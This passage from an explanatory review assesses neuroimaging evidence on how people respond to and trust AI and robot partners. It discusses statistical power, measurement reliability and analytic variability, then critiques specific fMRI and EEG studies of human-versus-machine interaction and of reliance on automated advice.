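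Low power also makes a significant result weaker evidence that the effect exists. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, at a significance threshold of 0.05. The 80 false hypotheses yield about four significant results. With 60% power, the true ones yield 12, so three-quarters of the significant results are correct. With 27% power, the true ones yield five or six, and fewer than 60% of the significant results are correct. The Bayes factor of a significant result is the power divided by 0.05, which is 12 in the first case and 5.4 in the second.

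Researchers disagree about how common low power is. An influential 2013 analysis took 49 meta-analyses, each pooling studies of one question, and treated the pooled results as the true effects. The 730 individual studies had a median power of 21% to detect those effects. They had reported 349 significant results, although their power implied only about 254, which suggests selective publication or analysis. Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalysed the same studies and found several distinct groups, so a single median describes them poorly. Power was extremely low where the meta-analysis had found no effect, which is almost inevitable because a study can "detect" an effect of zero only by a false alarm. The 21% median is therefore a reason for caution about neuroscience in general, but a poor estimate of the power of any particular scanning study of people using AI.

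### Comparing people with one another

To correlate brain activity with trust, researchers also need a brain measurement that stays roughly the same when they repeat it. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, pooled 56 articles in which people did the same fMRI task at least twice. They used the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is near 0 if people's positions relative to one another in the first scan don't predict their positions in the second, and 1 if everyone keeps the same position. Experiments that published all their coefficients averaged 0.40, well below the 0.6 that researchers conventionally count as good. Experiments that published only the coefficients above some cutoff averaged 0.71, another example of the winner's curse.

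To check whether older scanners explained the low figure, Elliott and colleagues also analysed 11 common tasks from two recent projects. One project scanned 45 people twice, about 140 days apart, and the other scanned 20 people twice, about 79 days apart. In the brain areas the tasks were meant to activate, the reliability coefficients ranged from 0.07 to 0.49. The coefficients for brain anatomy in the same projects were mostly around 0.9, so the scanners did not cause the low reliability.

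Yet all 11 tasks strongly activated the expected areas in the group as a whole. Psychologists had designed the tasks to produce a similar response in everyone, which leaves few differences between people to measure. Subtracting one condition from another also removes some of what is stable about a person and keeps the noise from both conditions. One of the tasks involved thinking about other minds, which is closely related to research on whether people attribute minds to AI. *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind* cites coefficients of only about 0.13 to 0.37 for that task.

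Unreliable measurement shrinks the correlation that researchers can observe. If the trust questionnaire were perfect and the brain measure had a reliability of 0.40, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.19. The chance of detecting it with 22 people would fall from 27% to about 13%, and reaching an 80% chance would take more than 214 people instead of 85. Low reliability over months is less of a problem for studies of trust in a particular conversation, because that trust may be a passing state. Elliott and colleagues suggest checking such measures for consistency within one session, since a mood is not expected to last 140 days.

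Marek and colleagues used three datasets, with about 50,000 people in total, to measure how strongly brain features correlate with personal characteristics such as cognitive ability and psychiatric symptoms. The brain features were structure and the way activity in different areas rises and falls together. In carefully cleaned data from 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01. The strongest 1% of correlations were above 0.06, and the largest that held up in a separate half of the data was 0.16.

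They then drew many small samples from the same data to imitate independent laboratories. With 25 people, the 99% confidence interval extended 0.52 either side of the true correlation, so one laboratory could find a strong positive relationship and another a strong negative one by chance. At sample sizes below 500, only about 5% of significant associations replicated in a second sample of the same size. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025) argue in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* that this way of estimating replication rates is biased. Even if they are right, the correlations in the full sample are still small.

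Most of Marek and colleagues' data came from people lying at rest, and general intelligence is very different from someone's reaction to a chatbot's mistake. A brain response that researchers provoke and measure minutes before asking about trust could plausibly correlate with it more strongly. But a study of 25 volunteers would need a correlation several times larger than any Marek and colleagues could replicate to support the claim that people with a more active amygdala trust AI less.

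### The case for small samples

Marek and colleagues restricted their warning about small brain studies to correlations across people. They found that averaging about 25 people gives an accurate picture of how the brain is organised in a group. Comparing each person with themselves removes the differences between people that would otherwise hide the effect.

In *Effect sizes in human functional neuroimaging*, Noble, Shearer and colleagues (2026) estimated effect sizes from 63 analyses of seven datasets covering 52,979 people, correcting for the inflation that comes from measuring thousands of brain areas at once. For psychological characteristics that differ between people, more than 99% of effects were below 0.2, and detecting even some of the strongest required more than 500 people. Within-person task effects were larger, and fewer than 25 people could be enough to detect the strongest.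 Tests that combine information from the whole brain also worked with samples that a single laboratory can recruit. But the average activation was modest, and detecting half of all activation effects would have required about 800 people.

The size of the effect therefore matters as much as the design. Sadil and Lindquist drew samples of 20 to 100 people from large datasets and compared the results with those from the full datasets. For language and movement tasks, 20 people were nearly always enough to detect the main areas. A social interaction task needed 40 to 60 people, and a gambling task needed 60 to 80. The gambling task is most like an experiment in which people win or lose money by relying on a partner. Fewer than 1% of voxels in that task showed even a medium-sized effect.

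Label designs probably fall at the difficult end of this range because they change only the stated source, whereas hearing a story differs from doing sums in many ways that strongly affect brain activity. Sadil and Lindquist think a new finding from 40 people can justify more research but needs replication before anyone treats it as established.

Researchers can also justify a small sample by collecting far more data from each person. *Longitudinal single-subject neuroimaging study reveals effects of daily environmental, physiological, and lifestyle* describes 30 scans of one person over 15 weeks. Pilot data indicated that 14 scans would give 95% power for its attention and memory tasks. *Population receptive field models capture the event-related magnetoencephalography response with millisecond resolution* reports recordings of the magnetic fields of five people's brains and treats each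 participant as a replication of the others. Gao and Ivanova (2026) report in *Scaling laws for group-constrained, subject-specific task fMRI analyses* that locating the relevant area separately in each brain yields much larger effects than averaging across brains whose areas don't quite line up.

Scanning a few people many times works better for studying vision and memory than for studying trust. A person can look at the same pattern a thousand times, but after an AI adviser has let them down several times, they will expect it to happen again, and their later responses will measure something else. Finding an effect in all five people scanned also doesn't show how common it is among people who are older, poorer or more suspicious of computers.

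### Seventy analyses of one dataset

Even if a study has enough participants, its result depends on how the researchers analyse the scans. They make dozens of decisions about correcting for head movement, blurring the images to reduce noise, modelling the blood response and drawing the borders of brain areas. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) tested how much these choices matter. The organisers gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and asked each team to use its usual methods to test the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain areas.

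No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result. For three others only about 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. On average across the nine hypotheses, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, and the maximum possible is 50%. For every hypothesis, at least four teams got a significant result from a defensible analysis. A laboratory could therefore have supported any of the nine by trying several analyses and publishing one that gave a significant result.

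The organisers also ran prediction markets, in which researchers bet money on the outcomes. Traders expected 60% to 70% of teams to report a significant result for the average hypothesis, but fewer than a third did. Even traders who had analysed the data overestimated the share.

The teams' brain maps agreed more than their yes-or-no answers did. Before the teams applied a significance threshold, the maps from a large cluster of them were strongly correlated, and pooling all the maps showed clear agreement about which areas were active. *Go Figure* complains that people usually cite the project for the disagreement and leave this out. Much of the variation came from how teams turned similar maps into yes-or-no answers, so a paper that publishes its full map gives readers far more information than one that lists only the areas that passed the threshold. Some of the variation came from errors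 by four teams, whose models failed to separate the effect of a possible gain from general activity during the task. Their maps came out nearly reversed.

The other instruments leave researchers similar freedom. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* lists EEG studies whose results changed with the filter, the number of trials or the electrode density. For fNIRS, *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* says there is no known dedicated tool for calculating how many participants a study needs.

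### Testing a decoder on new people, tasks and sites

Decoders may get around weak signals in single areas, but they are prone to overfitting. A scan contains tens of thousands of voxels and a typical study only a few dozen people, so many different weightings of the voxels will sort those people correctly, some by capturing real differences and others by fitting noise. Varoquaux and Thirion (2014), in *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging*, point out that many different brain maps can predict about equally well, so a map of the voxels a decoder uses does not reliably show where trust happens in the brain.

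Researchers detect overfitting by testing the decoder on data that wasn't used to build it. Marek and colleagues trained models on almost 2,000 people to predict personal characteristics from brain patterns. The average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.46 in the training data but only 0.17 in new people. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that such models can replicate without thousands of participants. Sadil and Lindquist's results are consistent with both views. A sample of fewer than 100 people is sometimes enough to show that a characteristic can be predicted at all, but a model with stable predictions and weights requires hundreds or thousands.

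In smaller studies, researchers usually hold out a few participants at a time, train the decoder on the rest, and repeat until everyone has been held out. This is a fair test only if every step of building the decoder excludes the held-out participants. If researchers first use all the participants to choose the voxels that best separate trust from distrust, the test data have already influenced the decoder. Small test groups also make it easier to get a high accuracy by chance. Guessing at random between two options gets at least 15 of 22 people right (68%) about once in 15 attempts.

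The easiest test of a decoder is to try it on new people, but passing that test doesn't show that it has learned the right thing. Varoquaux and Thirion raise this doubt about the eight-task decoder that Poldrack and colleagues trained. The new people had done the same experiments as the training group, so the decoder may have been recognising the experiments rather than the mental processes. A decoder of trust in AI could fail in the same way if the adviser was usually right in the "trust" trials and usually wrong in the "distrust" trials. It would then be detecting the adviser's errors rather than distrust. Testing it on a task where people distrust an adviser that is always right would expose the problem. Testing it at a second site, with another scanner and different volunteers, would show whether it depends on some quirk of the first laboratory.

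### What to check in a brain study of AI

Sample size is hard to interpret without knowing whether a study compares conditions within each person or compares different people. For a within-person difference, the smallest effect size that could have been significant is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of participants. With 30 people that is about 0.37, so a paper reporting "no difference" between a human and an AI adviser would probably have missed an effect smaller than that.

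Preregistration means that the researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan before they saw the data. Readers can check the plan to see whether the brain area in the headline is the one the researchers named beforehand. An unplanned finding may be true, but its significance test loses most of its meaning, because nobody knows how many other analyses the researchers would have accepted.

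Correction for multiple tests should cover more than voxels. A study that tests activity in six brain areas against answers to five questions about trust has run 30 tests. If no real effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 79%.

A replication should use new participants, and more of them than the original study, preferably in another laboratory. If the original result only just reached significance, an exact repeat with the same number of people has about a 50% chance of reaching it again, even if the original estimate of the effect was accurate. The chance is lower still given the winner's curse, the tendency of significant results from small studies to overestimate effects. One failed repeat of that size is therefore weak evidence against the original finding.

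## Does the brain respond differently when people think they are talking to a machine?

Since the early 2000s, researchers have scanned people's brains while they interact with human and machine partners, mostly to find out whether people think about a machine's mind as they think about a person's. The machine was usually a computer opponent or a robot, and only recently a language model. When brain activity differs between the two conditions, the cause may be what participants believed about their partner, but it may also be the partner's face, voice, wording or timing, or the extra effort that participants made with one of them. The more of these other factors the researchers kept the same, the more a study can show about the effect of beliefs.

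### Games against partners that played at random

In *Can Machines Think?* (Krach, Hegel and colleagues, 2008), 20 men played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each man played four partners: a computer, a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons, a robot called BARTHOC Jr. with the face and upper body of a small child, and a male researcher. Each participant first sat at a table with all four and practised against them. In the scanner, he saw a picture of his next partner, and after that the screen showed only a crosshair and the scores. Every partner's moves came from a random sequence, but none of the participants realized this.

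Activity in the right temporoparietal junction (TPJ) and the medial frontal cortex was lowest when participants played the computer and rose steadily with the Lego arms, the child-like robot and the man. Participants also said afterwards that the more human-like partners were more fun to play and seemed more intelligent. Because the moves were random, these differences must come from what participants had seen and believed beforehand, which includes more than beliefs about minds. Krach and colleagues think that participants probably also imagined their partner pressing the buttons, since they had watched the robots and the man do this at the table but had seen no movement from the computer.

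The steady rise also depends on the assumption that the partners could be numbered from 1 to 4 for human likeness, which the researchers had no established way of measuring. Looks may not be the right scale, since Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues conclude in *Beyond human-likeness* that whether people attribute mental states to a robot depends more on how social it is than on how human it looks.

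The participants' behaviour stayed the same while the TPJ response rose. They cooperated in about 40% of rounds whoever the partner was, and took equally long to decide. Cooperation is a weak measure of trust here because of the payoffs. Each player earned 20 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, he earned 20 and his partner 10. Defecting therefore never earned a player more points than cooperating would have, though it could put him ahead of his partner. Still, no other behaviour in the experiment is a better measure of trust.

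In a 2012 experiment by Thierry Chaminade and colleagues, participants played a variant of rock, paper, scissors against a person, a computer that moved at random, and a robot they believed had artificial intelligence. *Re-imaging the intentional stance* (Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues, 2020) summarises the results. The TPJ, the medial prefrontal cortex and the right thalamus responded more to the person than to the random computer. When Chaminade and colleagues compared the person with the robot, only the TPJ's response differed, and they concluded that the TPJ was specifically involved in thinking about human minds.

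Abu-Akel and colleagues object that in such experiments the human opponent always had a strategy and the computer often had none, so the TPJ might respond to the strategy rather than to the belief that the opponent is human. They told 24 students that they would play rock, paper, scissors against four opponents: a professional player, a person who followed a script, an intelligent program that analysed their play, and a program that followed a script. All four were the same program, which played at random. To make the supposed human opponents convincing, the researchers had them fail to respond in 3% of rounds.

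Activity in the TPJ on both sides of the brain and in several other mentalizing areas was higher when people played a supposedly active opponent than when they played a scripted one, averaged across human and computer opponents. Playing a human instead of a computer made a difference in fewer areas, the right TPJ and an area in the middle of the frontal lobes. Some of the effects that earlier researchers attributed to the partner being human may therefore have come from the partner having a strategy worth guessing. If so, brain responses to a machine that adapts to its user should be closer to those for a human than responses to a machine that moves at random.

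Studies do not all agree on which brain areas respond more to humans than to machines. Ge and Han (2008), in *Distinct Neurocognitive Strategies for Comprehensions of Human and Artificial Intelligence*, scanned people while they worked out how a person or a computer had reasoned. The precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back, became more active only for the person's reasoning. Wang and Quadflieg (2015), in *In our own image?*, showed 26 people scenes of humans interacting either with each other or with robots, and the precuneus responded more to the scenes with robots. The tasks were very different, but precuneus activity cannot serve as a sign that someone regards a partner as human.

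### Live conversations with a person and a robot head

Rauchbauer, Nazarian and colleagues (2019) used free conversation instead of games in *Brain activity during reciprocal social interaction investigated using conversational robots*. Their paper is the main source for claims about how the brain responds to talking with a machine.

*Causal Analysis of Activity in Social Brain Areas During Human-Agent Conversation* (De Castro Martins, Chaminade and Cavazza, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants thought they had joined a marketing study. They believed the researchers wanted to see whether people could work out an advertising campaign's aim by discussing its pictures. The pictures showed fruits and vegetables dressed as superheroes, or rotten fruits with human features. Each participant met a "fellow participant" of the same sex, who was in fact a member of the research team,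 then lay in the scanner and talked alternately to this person and to a robot over live video.

The robot was a Furhat, a plastic head with a moving face projected onto it from behind. The researchers matched its face and voice to the sex of the human partner and added accessories such as a wig. Participants believed the robot spoke for itself, but the human partner chose its replies on a touchpad, an arrangement known as a Wizard of Oz set-up. The written replies ranged from "Yes" to specific guesses about the campaign, and software spoke the chosen ones aloud.

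In the study by Rauchbauer and colleagues, each participant completed four sessions of six one-minute conversations, for a total of 12 minutes with the person and 12 with the robot. The final sample was 21 people. The researchers predicted that the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) and the medial prefrontal cortex, as markers of mentalizing, would be active only in the human conversations. They predicted the same for the hypothalamus and the amygdala, two small structures deep in the brain, as markers of social motivation. The TPJ, hypothalamus and amygdala did respond more to the human, but the medial prefrontal cortex did not.

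The two partners differed in much more than what they were:

- **Wording.** The person could say anything, while the robot had a fixed stock of replies.
- **Voice and face.** The robot had a synthetic voice and gave few of the expressions that accompany human speech.
- **Timing.** The operator's choice took time, and the software then added a few tenths of a second.
- **Length.** Torubarova, Arvidsson and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Conversational Dynamics in Human-Robot Interaction with fMRI*, measured the recordings and found that the person's utterances averaged 2.1 seconds and the robot's 1.3.
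- **Order.** Every session began with the person, and participants discussed two of the session's three pictures with the person before they discussed them with the robot.

Rauchbauer and colleagues wanted to study human conversation and used the robot as a control condition, so they had reason to make the contrast large. The design is much less suited to questions about AI, because any of the differences above could have produced the brain result. Participants' brains might also have responded more weakly to a person who could answer only by picking stock phrases from a touchpad. De Castro Martins and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to this particular robot, with its appearance and behaviour.

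### Was talking to the robot less pleasant?

The French national research organisation CNRS announced the results in a press release, *Speaking with a robot is not as pleasant as talking to a human*. The release cites two findings to support this claim. The amygdala and the basal ganglia (deep structures that include the striatum), which are part of the brain's reward circuits, responded more to the human. So did the hypothalamus, which produces oxytocin, and oxytocin promotes social bonds.

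Inferring reward from activity in the amygdala and basal ganglia, or oxytocin release from activity in the hypothalamus, is reverse inference, and none of these areas is selective enough to support it. The amygdala is at least as well known for responding to threat as for any role in reward. The basal ganglia help to control movement, including speech, so they could respond differently if participants talked more to one partner. The hypothalamus also regulates hunger, body temperature and the release of stress hormones, and a rise in blood oxygen does not show which of its cells were active. Nobody measured oxytocin in this comparison, and even a measured rise could have reflected stress, since participants had only just met their human partner.

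The headline may still be true. Krach's participants reported more fun with human-like partners, and people plausibly prefer a partner who can laugh at their jokes to one limited to set phrases. But the evidence for such a preference is people's own reports, and CNRS cited no ratings of pleasantness. If participants had rated the robot as the more pleasant partner, the brain map would not have been a reason to disbelieve them. The headline also generalizes from one slow robot with a limited script to robots in general.

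### Reanalyses of the same conversations

Several teams have reanalysed the data that Rauchbauer and colleagues shared. Hogenhuis and Hortensius (2022), in *Domain‐specific and domain‐general neural network engagement during human–robot interactions*, analysed listening and speaking separately in 22 of the participants. Areas for language and for perceiving other people were more active when participants listened to the robot than when they listened to the human. Areas associated with thinking about other minds showed no difference. Hogenhuis and Hortensius conclude that the brain responds differently to the two partners at a perceptual level but not at a higher cognitive one.

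Torubarova and colleagues found much the same with 23 participants. Auditory cortex responded more to the robot's speech, even when the researchers counted only 0.6 seconds of each utterance to allow for the difference in length. Just before participants spoke, auditory and visual areas were more active if they were answering the human. The researchers suspect that participants were still taking in the human's words and gestures, which listeners use to judge when to start talking. They too found no difference in mentalizing areas, and they attribute their results to the robot's behaviour, including its long gaps.

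One analysis found a stronger TPJ response to the human, and two others of nearly the same recordings found no difference in mentalizing areas. The original analysis treated each minute as a single block, pauses included, while the later ones modelled the parts of each minute separately. With only 22 or 23 people, the later teams may also have missed a modest difference. The finding that held across teams was greater activity in listeners' auditory areas in response to a synthetic voice with odd timing.

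Spatola and Chaminade (2022), in *Precuneus brain response changes differently during human–robot and human–human dyadic social interaction*, asked instead whether the response changed over the 12 conversations with each partner. Five of the 247 brain areas they tested passed a threshold of 0.001, which should produce about one false positive in every four such studies. Four of the five were in the posterior cingulate cortex, next to the precuneus. Activity there rose from conversation to conversation with the human and stayed flat with the robot. The fifth area, which helps process faces, responded less and less to the robot's face, probably because the novelty wore off.

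Spatola and Chaminade suggest that the rise "could represent the building of familiarity or trust". They did not measure trust, and other functions of the posterior cingulate that they review could also explain the rise. The region takes part in remembering one's past, recognising people and places, and imagining the future. It also belongs to a network that is more active when people rest than when they concentrate on a task. Its activity might therefore rise because participants found the human conversations easier as they went on, or because they had more earlier remarks to remember. The robot could hardly refer back to anything, so participants had little shared history with it to recall.

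The robot's limited behaviour makes other missing effects hard to interpret too. According to *Perceived facial happiness during conversation correlates with insular and hypothalamus activity*, activity in the front of the insula and in the hypothalamus rose with the happiness in the human partner's face but not with that in the robot's. Such a correlation is harder to detect when the robot has few expressions. *Interpretable prediction of brain activity during conversations from multimodal behavioral signals* reports that models predicting brain activity from the partners' behaviour performed closer to chance for the robot conversations than for the human ones, and gives the limited nature of the robot conversations as one reason.

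The newest reanalysis complicates the idea that people think less about a robot's mind than a human's. In slides on unpublished work, *Using fMRI to assess the social competence of an autonomous conversational robot*, Di Pasquasio (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to identify utterances about mental states. These utterances produced more activity than others in the TPJ, the posterior cingulate and the medial frontal cortex when participants listened to the robot, but not when they listened to the human. Di Pasquasio suggests that understanding a robot's point of view takes extra effort. If so, a strong TPJ response would indicate a partner who is hard to understand, whereas Rauchbauer and colleagues took it as a sign that the partner was human.

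All analyses of these recordings draw on one experiment, with the same 25 or so people, the same robot and the same human partners. Any effect of the robot's voice or the fixed order of conversations would therefore carry over to every reanalysis.

### Separating the partner from the label

*Implicit Perception of Differences between NLP‐Produced and Human‐Produced Language* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared text from chatbots with text from people when readers could not tell which was which. The mentalizing network still responded differently. Beliefs about the source cannot easily explain this, so the cause was probably something in the wording, such as how well one remark followed from the last. The finding also casts doubt on the robot conversations as evidence that belief matters, because the wording there differed far more and the robot's stock replies could themselves have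 changed activity in mentalizing areas. The paper appeared in February 2023, and text from current language models might give a different result.

A label design changes what participants are told about their partner while keeping the partner the same. *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, a set of slides by Metzgar from Princeton University, describes a study still in preparation in which 23 people each held 40 spoken conversations in the scanner. Metzgar labelled some partners as human and others as AI, but all were AI with the same system prompt, the instructions that set a language model's behaviour. Participants rated the conversations with supposed humans as better and felt more connected to those partners.

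These ratings support something like the CNRS headline better than the brain scans did, but they point to a different cause. People enjoyed the same kind of partner less when they thought it was a machine, so part of the preference comes from that belief and would remain however much the robot improved.

Metzgar's participants also behaved differently under the two labels. They used more words and said "like" more often with supposed humans, and used more phrases about mental states with supposed AIs. These three differences only just reached significance, and Metzgar compared about two dozen measures, of which one would be expected to differ by chance. Still, they illustrate a limit of the label design in conversation, where a language model replies to what people say. If the label changes what participants say, the replies soon differ as well. Metzgar's contrast of brain activity under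 the two labels also includes the work of producing more words, along with any difference in belief.

A study that varies belief and reality independently could separate these effects. Di Pasquasio's slides from December 2025 describe one with 30 participants, in which every partner appears as the same Furhat head with the same synthetic voice. Either a person or GPT-4o controls what the head says, and participants are led to believe they are talking to one or the other, whether or not that is true. The design tests whether TPJ activity follows what participants believe, which would be an effect of the label, or who is actually speaking, which would be an effect of the conversation. The slides give the design and hypotheses but no results.

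### Feedback from a supposedly conscious AI

In *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of diverging conversations by reducing the partner's contribution to a coloured circle. They preregistered the study and analysed EEG recordings from 40 people, mostly young women. Each participant first met a stranger, and the two introduced themselves on camera. The researchers then told participants that three sources had judged their personality: the stranger, ChatGPT, and "AICA-2", an invented AI described as capable of conscious processing. The two AIs had supposedly analysed a transcript of the meeting.

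In each trial an adjective appeared, followed by a circle whose colour meant a positive, neutral or negative verdict. The researchers assigned the verdicts at random rather than having a person or AI judge anyone, and gave every source the same mix, so neither wording nor voice could explain a difference between sources.

Peters and colleagues chose in advance to measure two event-related potentials. The early posterior negativity is a negative voltage at the back of the head about 0.3 seconds after the circle appears, which researchers associate with early attention. The late positive potential follows between 0.4 and 1 second and is associated with more thorough evaluation. After seeing the data, the team added a third measurement towards the front of the head, where the late response seemed to vary more between sources. The table gives the differences between sources in standard deviations.

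| Comparison | Early response (left side) | Late response | Late response, frontal (added later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human above ChatGPT | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Human above AICA-2 | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| AICA-2 above ChatGPT | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.24 |

The late response was larger for the human than for either AI, and this is the firmest result because it appeared in a measurement chosen beforehand. The evidence that the brain responds differently to an AI described as conscious is much weaker. AICA-2 differed from ChatGPT in the early response on the left side of the head, but the right side showed no significant effect of source, and the late response differed only in the measurement added afterwards. Participants also hardly accepted the description, rating AICA-2 only 0.37 standard deviations more conscious than ChatGPT, compared with 2.4 for the human.

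People who rated AICA-2 as more conscious also showed a larger early response to it, with a correlation of 0.43 in a sample of 40 (95% confidence interval about 0.13 to 0.65). The analysis was exploratory, and neither measurement of the late response showed such a relationship, so the finding needs to be replicated in a new sample before anyone relies on it.

The sources were represented by identical circles but differed in familiarity. Participants had met the human face to face and knew ChatGPT from everyday life, whereas AICA-2 was new to them and came with a user agreement to sign. Novelty alone might attract early attention. Peters and colleagues acknowledge this difference and note that participants may have discounted implausible verdicts more readily when they came from an AI.

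Participants in the study also found human feedback more arousing, but praise did not please them more, and criticism did not upset them more, when it came from a person. The EEG difference between positive and negative feedback did not depend on the source either. The larger response to human feedback apparently reflects greater attention to both praise and criticism, but this does not show that participants believed the feedback more.

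### Thinking about a partner and trusting it

These experiments establish the weakest of the four claims set out at the beginning, that the brain responds differently to a partner people believe is human. The games and the EEG study support it best because the partner's moves or verdicts were random in both, and only the surroundings changed.

The studies using games give moderate support to the next claim, that a particular mental process occurred. Abu-Akel and colleagues strengthened this evidence by having the same participants read stories about people with false beliefs and about outdated photographs, a standard way to locate the brain areas that respond to thinking about minds. The conversation studies conflict on whether people mentalize more about humans than about machines. These results cannot support claims about a change in trust or opinion, or about lasting change, because none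 of them measures trust and a single session cannot show what persists after it.

Even if more activity in mentalizing areas reliably indicated more mentalizing, it would not measure trust. Abu-Akel's participants showed more of this activity against an opponent who was actively trying to beat them than against one who was following a script. They had good reason to work out what the active opponent was thinking, but no reason to trust him. If a chatbot one day produces as strong a TPJ response as a person does, users may have accepted it as a companion, or they may be wondering what its owner wants from them.

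People can also trust a system without mentalizing, by judging how capable it is from its record. A driver whose TPJ hardly responds to a navigation system may still follow its directions down an unlit road at night.

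## Does brain activity track trust in a machine's advice?

Researchers can compare brain activity with whether a person accepts or rejects advice. In most of the experiments below, participants believed that software was judging luggage, arrows, faces or songs, but the experimenters had scripted its answers so they could control how often it was wrong and see how that affected people's trust.

### Advice at a luggage scanner

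A George Mason University group, funded by the US Air Force, ran three fMRI experiments in which people looked for a knife in X-ray images of bags, the luggage task from Hopko and Mehta's review. In *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines* (Goodyear, Parasuraman and colleagues, 2016), the adviser raised false alarms. Twelve participants read that the adviser was a human expert, and another twelve read that it was an expert machine. In each of 64 trials, the adviser recommended searching or clearing a bag. The participant studied the X-ray for four seconds, accepted or rejected the recommendation, and then saw whether that decision was correct. Participants started with $40 and lost 30 cents for each mistake.

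Half the bags held a knife. The adviser flagged all of these, but it also flagged four in five of the bags without one, so only five in nine of its recommendations to search were right. Ten people who did the task without an adviser performed better than either group.

Acceptance of bad advice fell more in the group with the human adviser than in the group with the machine (p = 0.027 for the difference in change between groups), although the researchers had expected people to lose faith faster in the machine. The paper also reports that the human-adviser group accepted less bad advice than the machine group in the second of the two runs (p = 0.040). But that test was one-tailed, which counts a difference in one direction only, and the researchers had predicted the other direction. A two-tailed test gives about 0.08. The study therefore provides some evidence that the groups changed differently,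 but little that they differed by the end.

The human adviser may have lost more trust because participants overestimated the human's reliability at first. In questionnaires before the task, they rated the human as more reliable than the machine, and far more reliable than the true 60%. Their ratings of the human's reliability then fell towards the true figure, and their trust fell too.

In six brain areas, including the posterior insula, the precuneus and the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), the difference in activity between the groups depended on the run and on whether the advice was good. All six appeared more active with the human adviser when people decided about bad advice in the first run, but the difference in acceptance came in the second run. Perhaps people were already reconsidering the human adviser before they began to reject the advice, but the study did not test that link.

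These brain results also come from only 12 people per group. For a voxel to pass the threshold, the groups had to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations, and at the peaks of the six areas they differed by 1.7 to 2.3. Few real effects are that large, so reporting only the voxels that passed has probably inflated these estimates (the winner's curse).

Goodyear and colleagues conclude that people use distinct mental mechanisms when they take advice from humans and from machines. This is a forward inference, and Henson's criteria for such inferences require brain areas to respond in different ways. All six areas in this study showed much the same pattern, which would also fit a single process that was more active in one group.

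### Which area drives which?

The researchers then used Granger causality analysis to look for influences among the six areas. This method tests whether the past signal from one area helps predict the present signal from another. Signals from the right posterior insula and the left precuneus helped predict each other and the signals from the other four areas, so the researchers call these two areas the "drivers" of the network.

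Prediction of this kind does not establish cause. Some area outside the six could have influenced the insula early and the TPJ later, so that insula activity predicted TPJ activity without causing it. The timing is also uncertain because blood vessels in one part of the brain may respond faster than those in another, and the scanner took an image only every two seconds. Goodyear and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating the neural activity behind each blood signal, so their result depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

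The p-values for these paths look too small for a study of 24 people. One path has a t-value of 4.06, which would give a p-value of about 0.0005 if each person counted once, but the paper reports 0.00003. The reported values fit a test that treated hundreds of time points as separate observations. Such a test is weak evidence that other people would show the same pattern. None of the path strengths correlated with how often participants accepted advice. To show that the insula drives these decisions, researchers would have to alter its activity and see whether people then accepted more or less advice.

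### The same task with other kinds of error

*Neural Signatures of Trust during Human-Automation Interactions* (Krueger, 2016) summarises all three luggage experiments. In the experiment on misses, which the group published in 2017, the adviser was again right 60% of the time but tended to clear bags that held a knife. In the third experiment, the adviser was right 90% of the time.

| Adviser | Acceptance of advice | Areas that the researchers emphasise |
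|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | Lower for the human at first, then equal | Dorsal striatum, ventromedial prefrontal cortex |
| Right 60%, false alarms | Fell more for the human | Posterior insula, precuneus |
| Right 60%, misses | Fell more for the machine | Lingual gyrus, fusiform gyrus |

Missing a knife is a more serious failure than searching a harmless bag, and people may expect a machine not to miss things. But the brain results also differed by type of error. The lingual and fusiform gyri process visual information, and Krueger connects them with attention to the image. A brain signature of trust in machines should appear whenever trust in a machine changes, and these experiments do not identify a single candidate.

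Krueger also defines trust as the rate at which people accept advice, which is a measure of reliance. Participants saw each bag before they decided, so they could reject a false alarm simply because they saw no knife. A change in acceptance may therefore reflect better searching as well as lower trust.

### EEG responses to a machine's errors

EEG can track brain activity in the first moments after a machine makes a mistake. When people press the wrong button in a quick task, a negative wave called the error-related negativity appears within a tenth of a second. A positive wave, the error positivity, follows, and researchers associate it with becoming aware of the mistake. Similar but later waves occur when people watch somebody else make a mistake.

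de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, looked for these waves in 19 people who watched four simulated algorithms. The task was to indicate which way an arrow pointed. Two of the algorithms were right 90% of the time and two were right 60%. Within each pair, participants read that top programmers had written one algorithm and poor programmers the other. After each block, they rated from 0 to 9 how far they trusted the algorithm to identify the target.

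The negative wave was larger after errors than after correct answers, but it was similar for all four algorithms. The positive wave varied with reliability, averaging 6.3 microvolts after an error by an algorithm that was 90% reliable and 3.6 after an error by one that was 60% reliable. It was also larger when participants gave the algorithm a higher trust rating.

de Visser and colleagues present the positive wave as a possible measure of trust that needs no questionnaire. The main rival explanation is surprise. An algorithm that is right 90% of the time seldom errs, so its errors are unexpected, and unexpected events produce larger waves of this kind. High reliability would then raise both the trust rating and the wave, and the two would be correlated even if trust had no effect on the brain response. The researchers themselves attribute the larger wave to the rarity of the errors. Their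 analysis of trust ratings did not hold reliability constant, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

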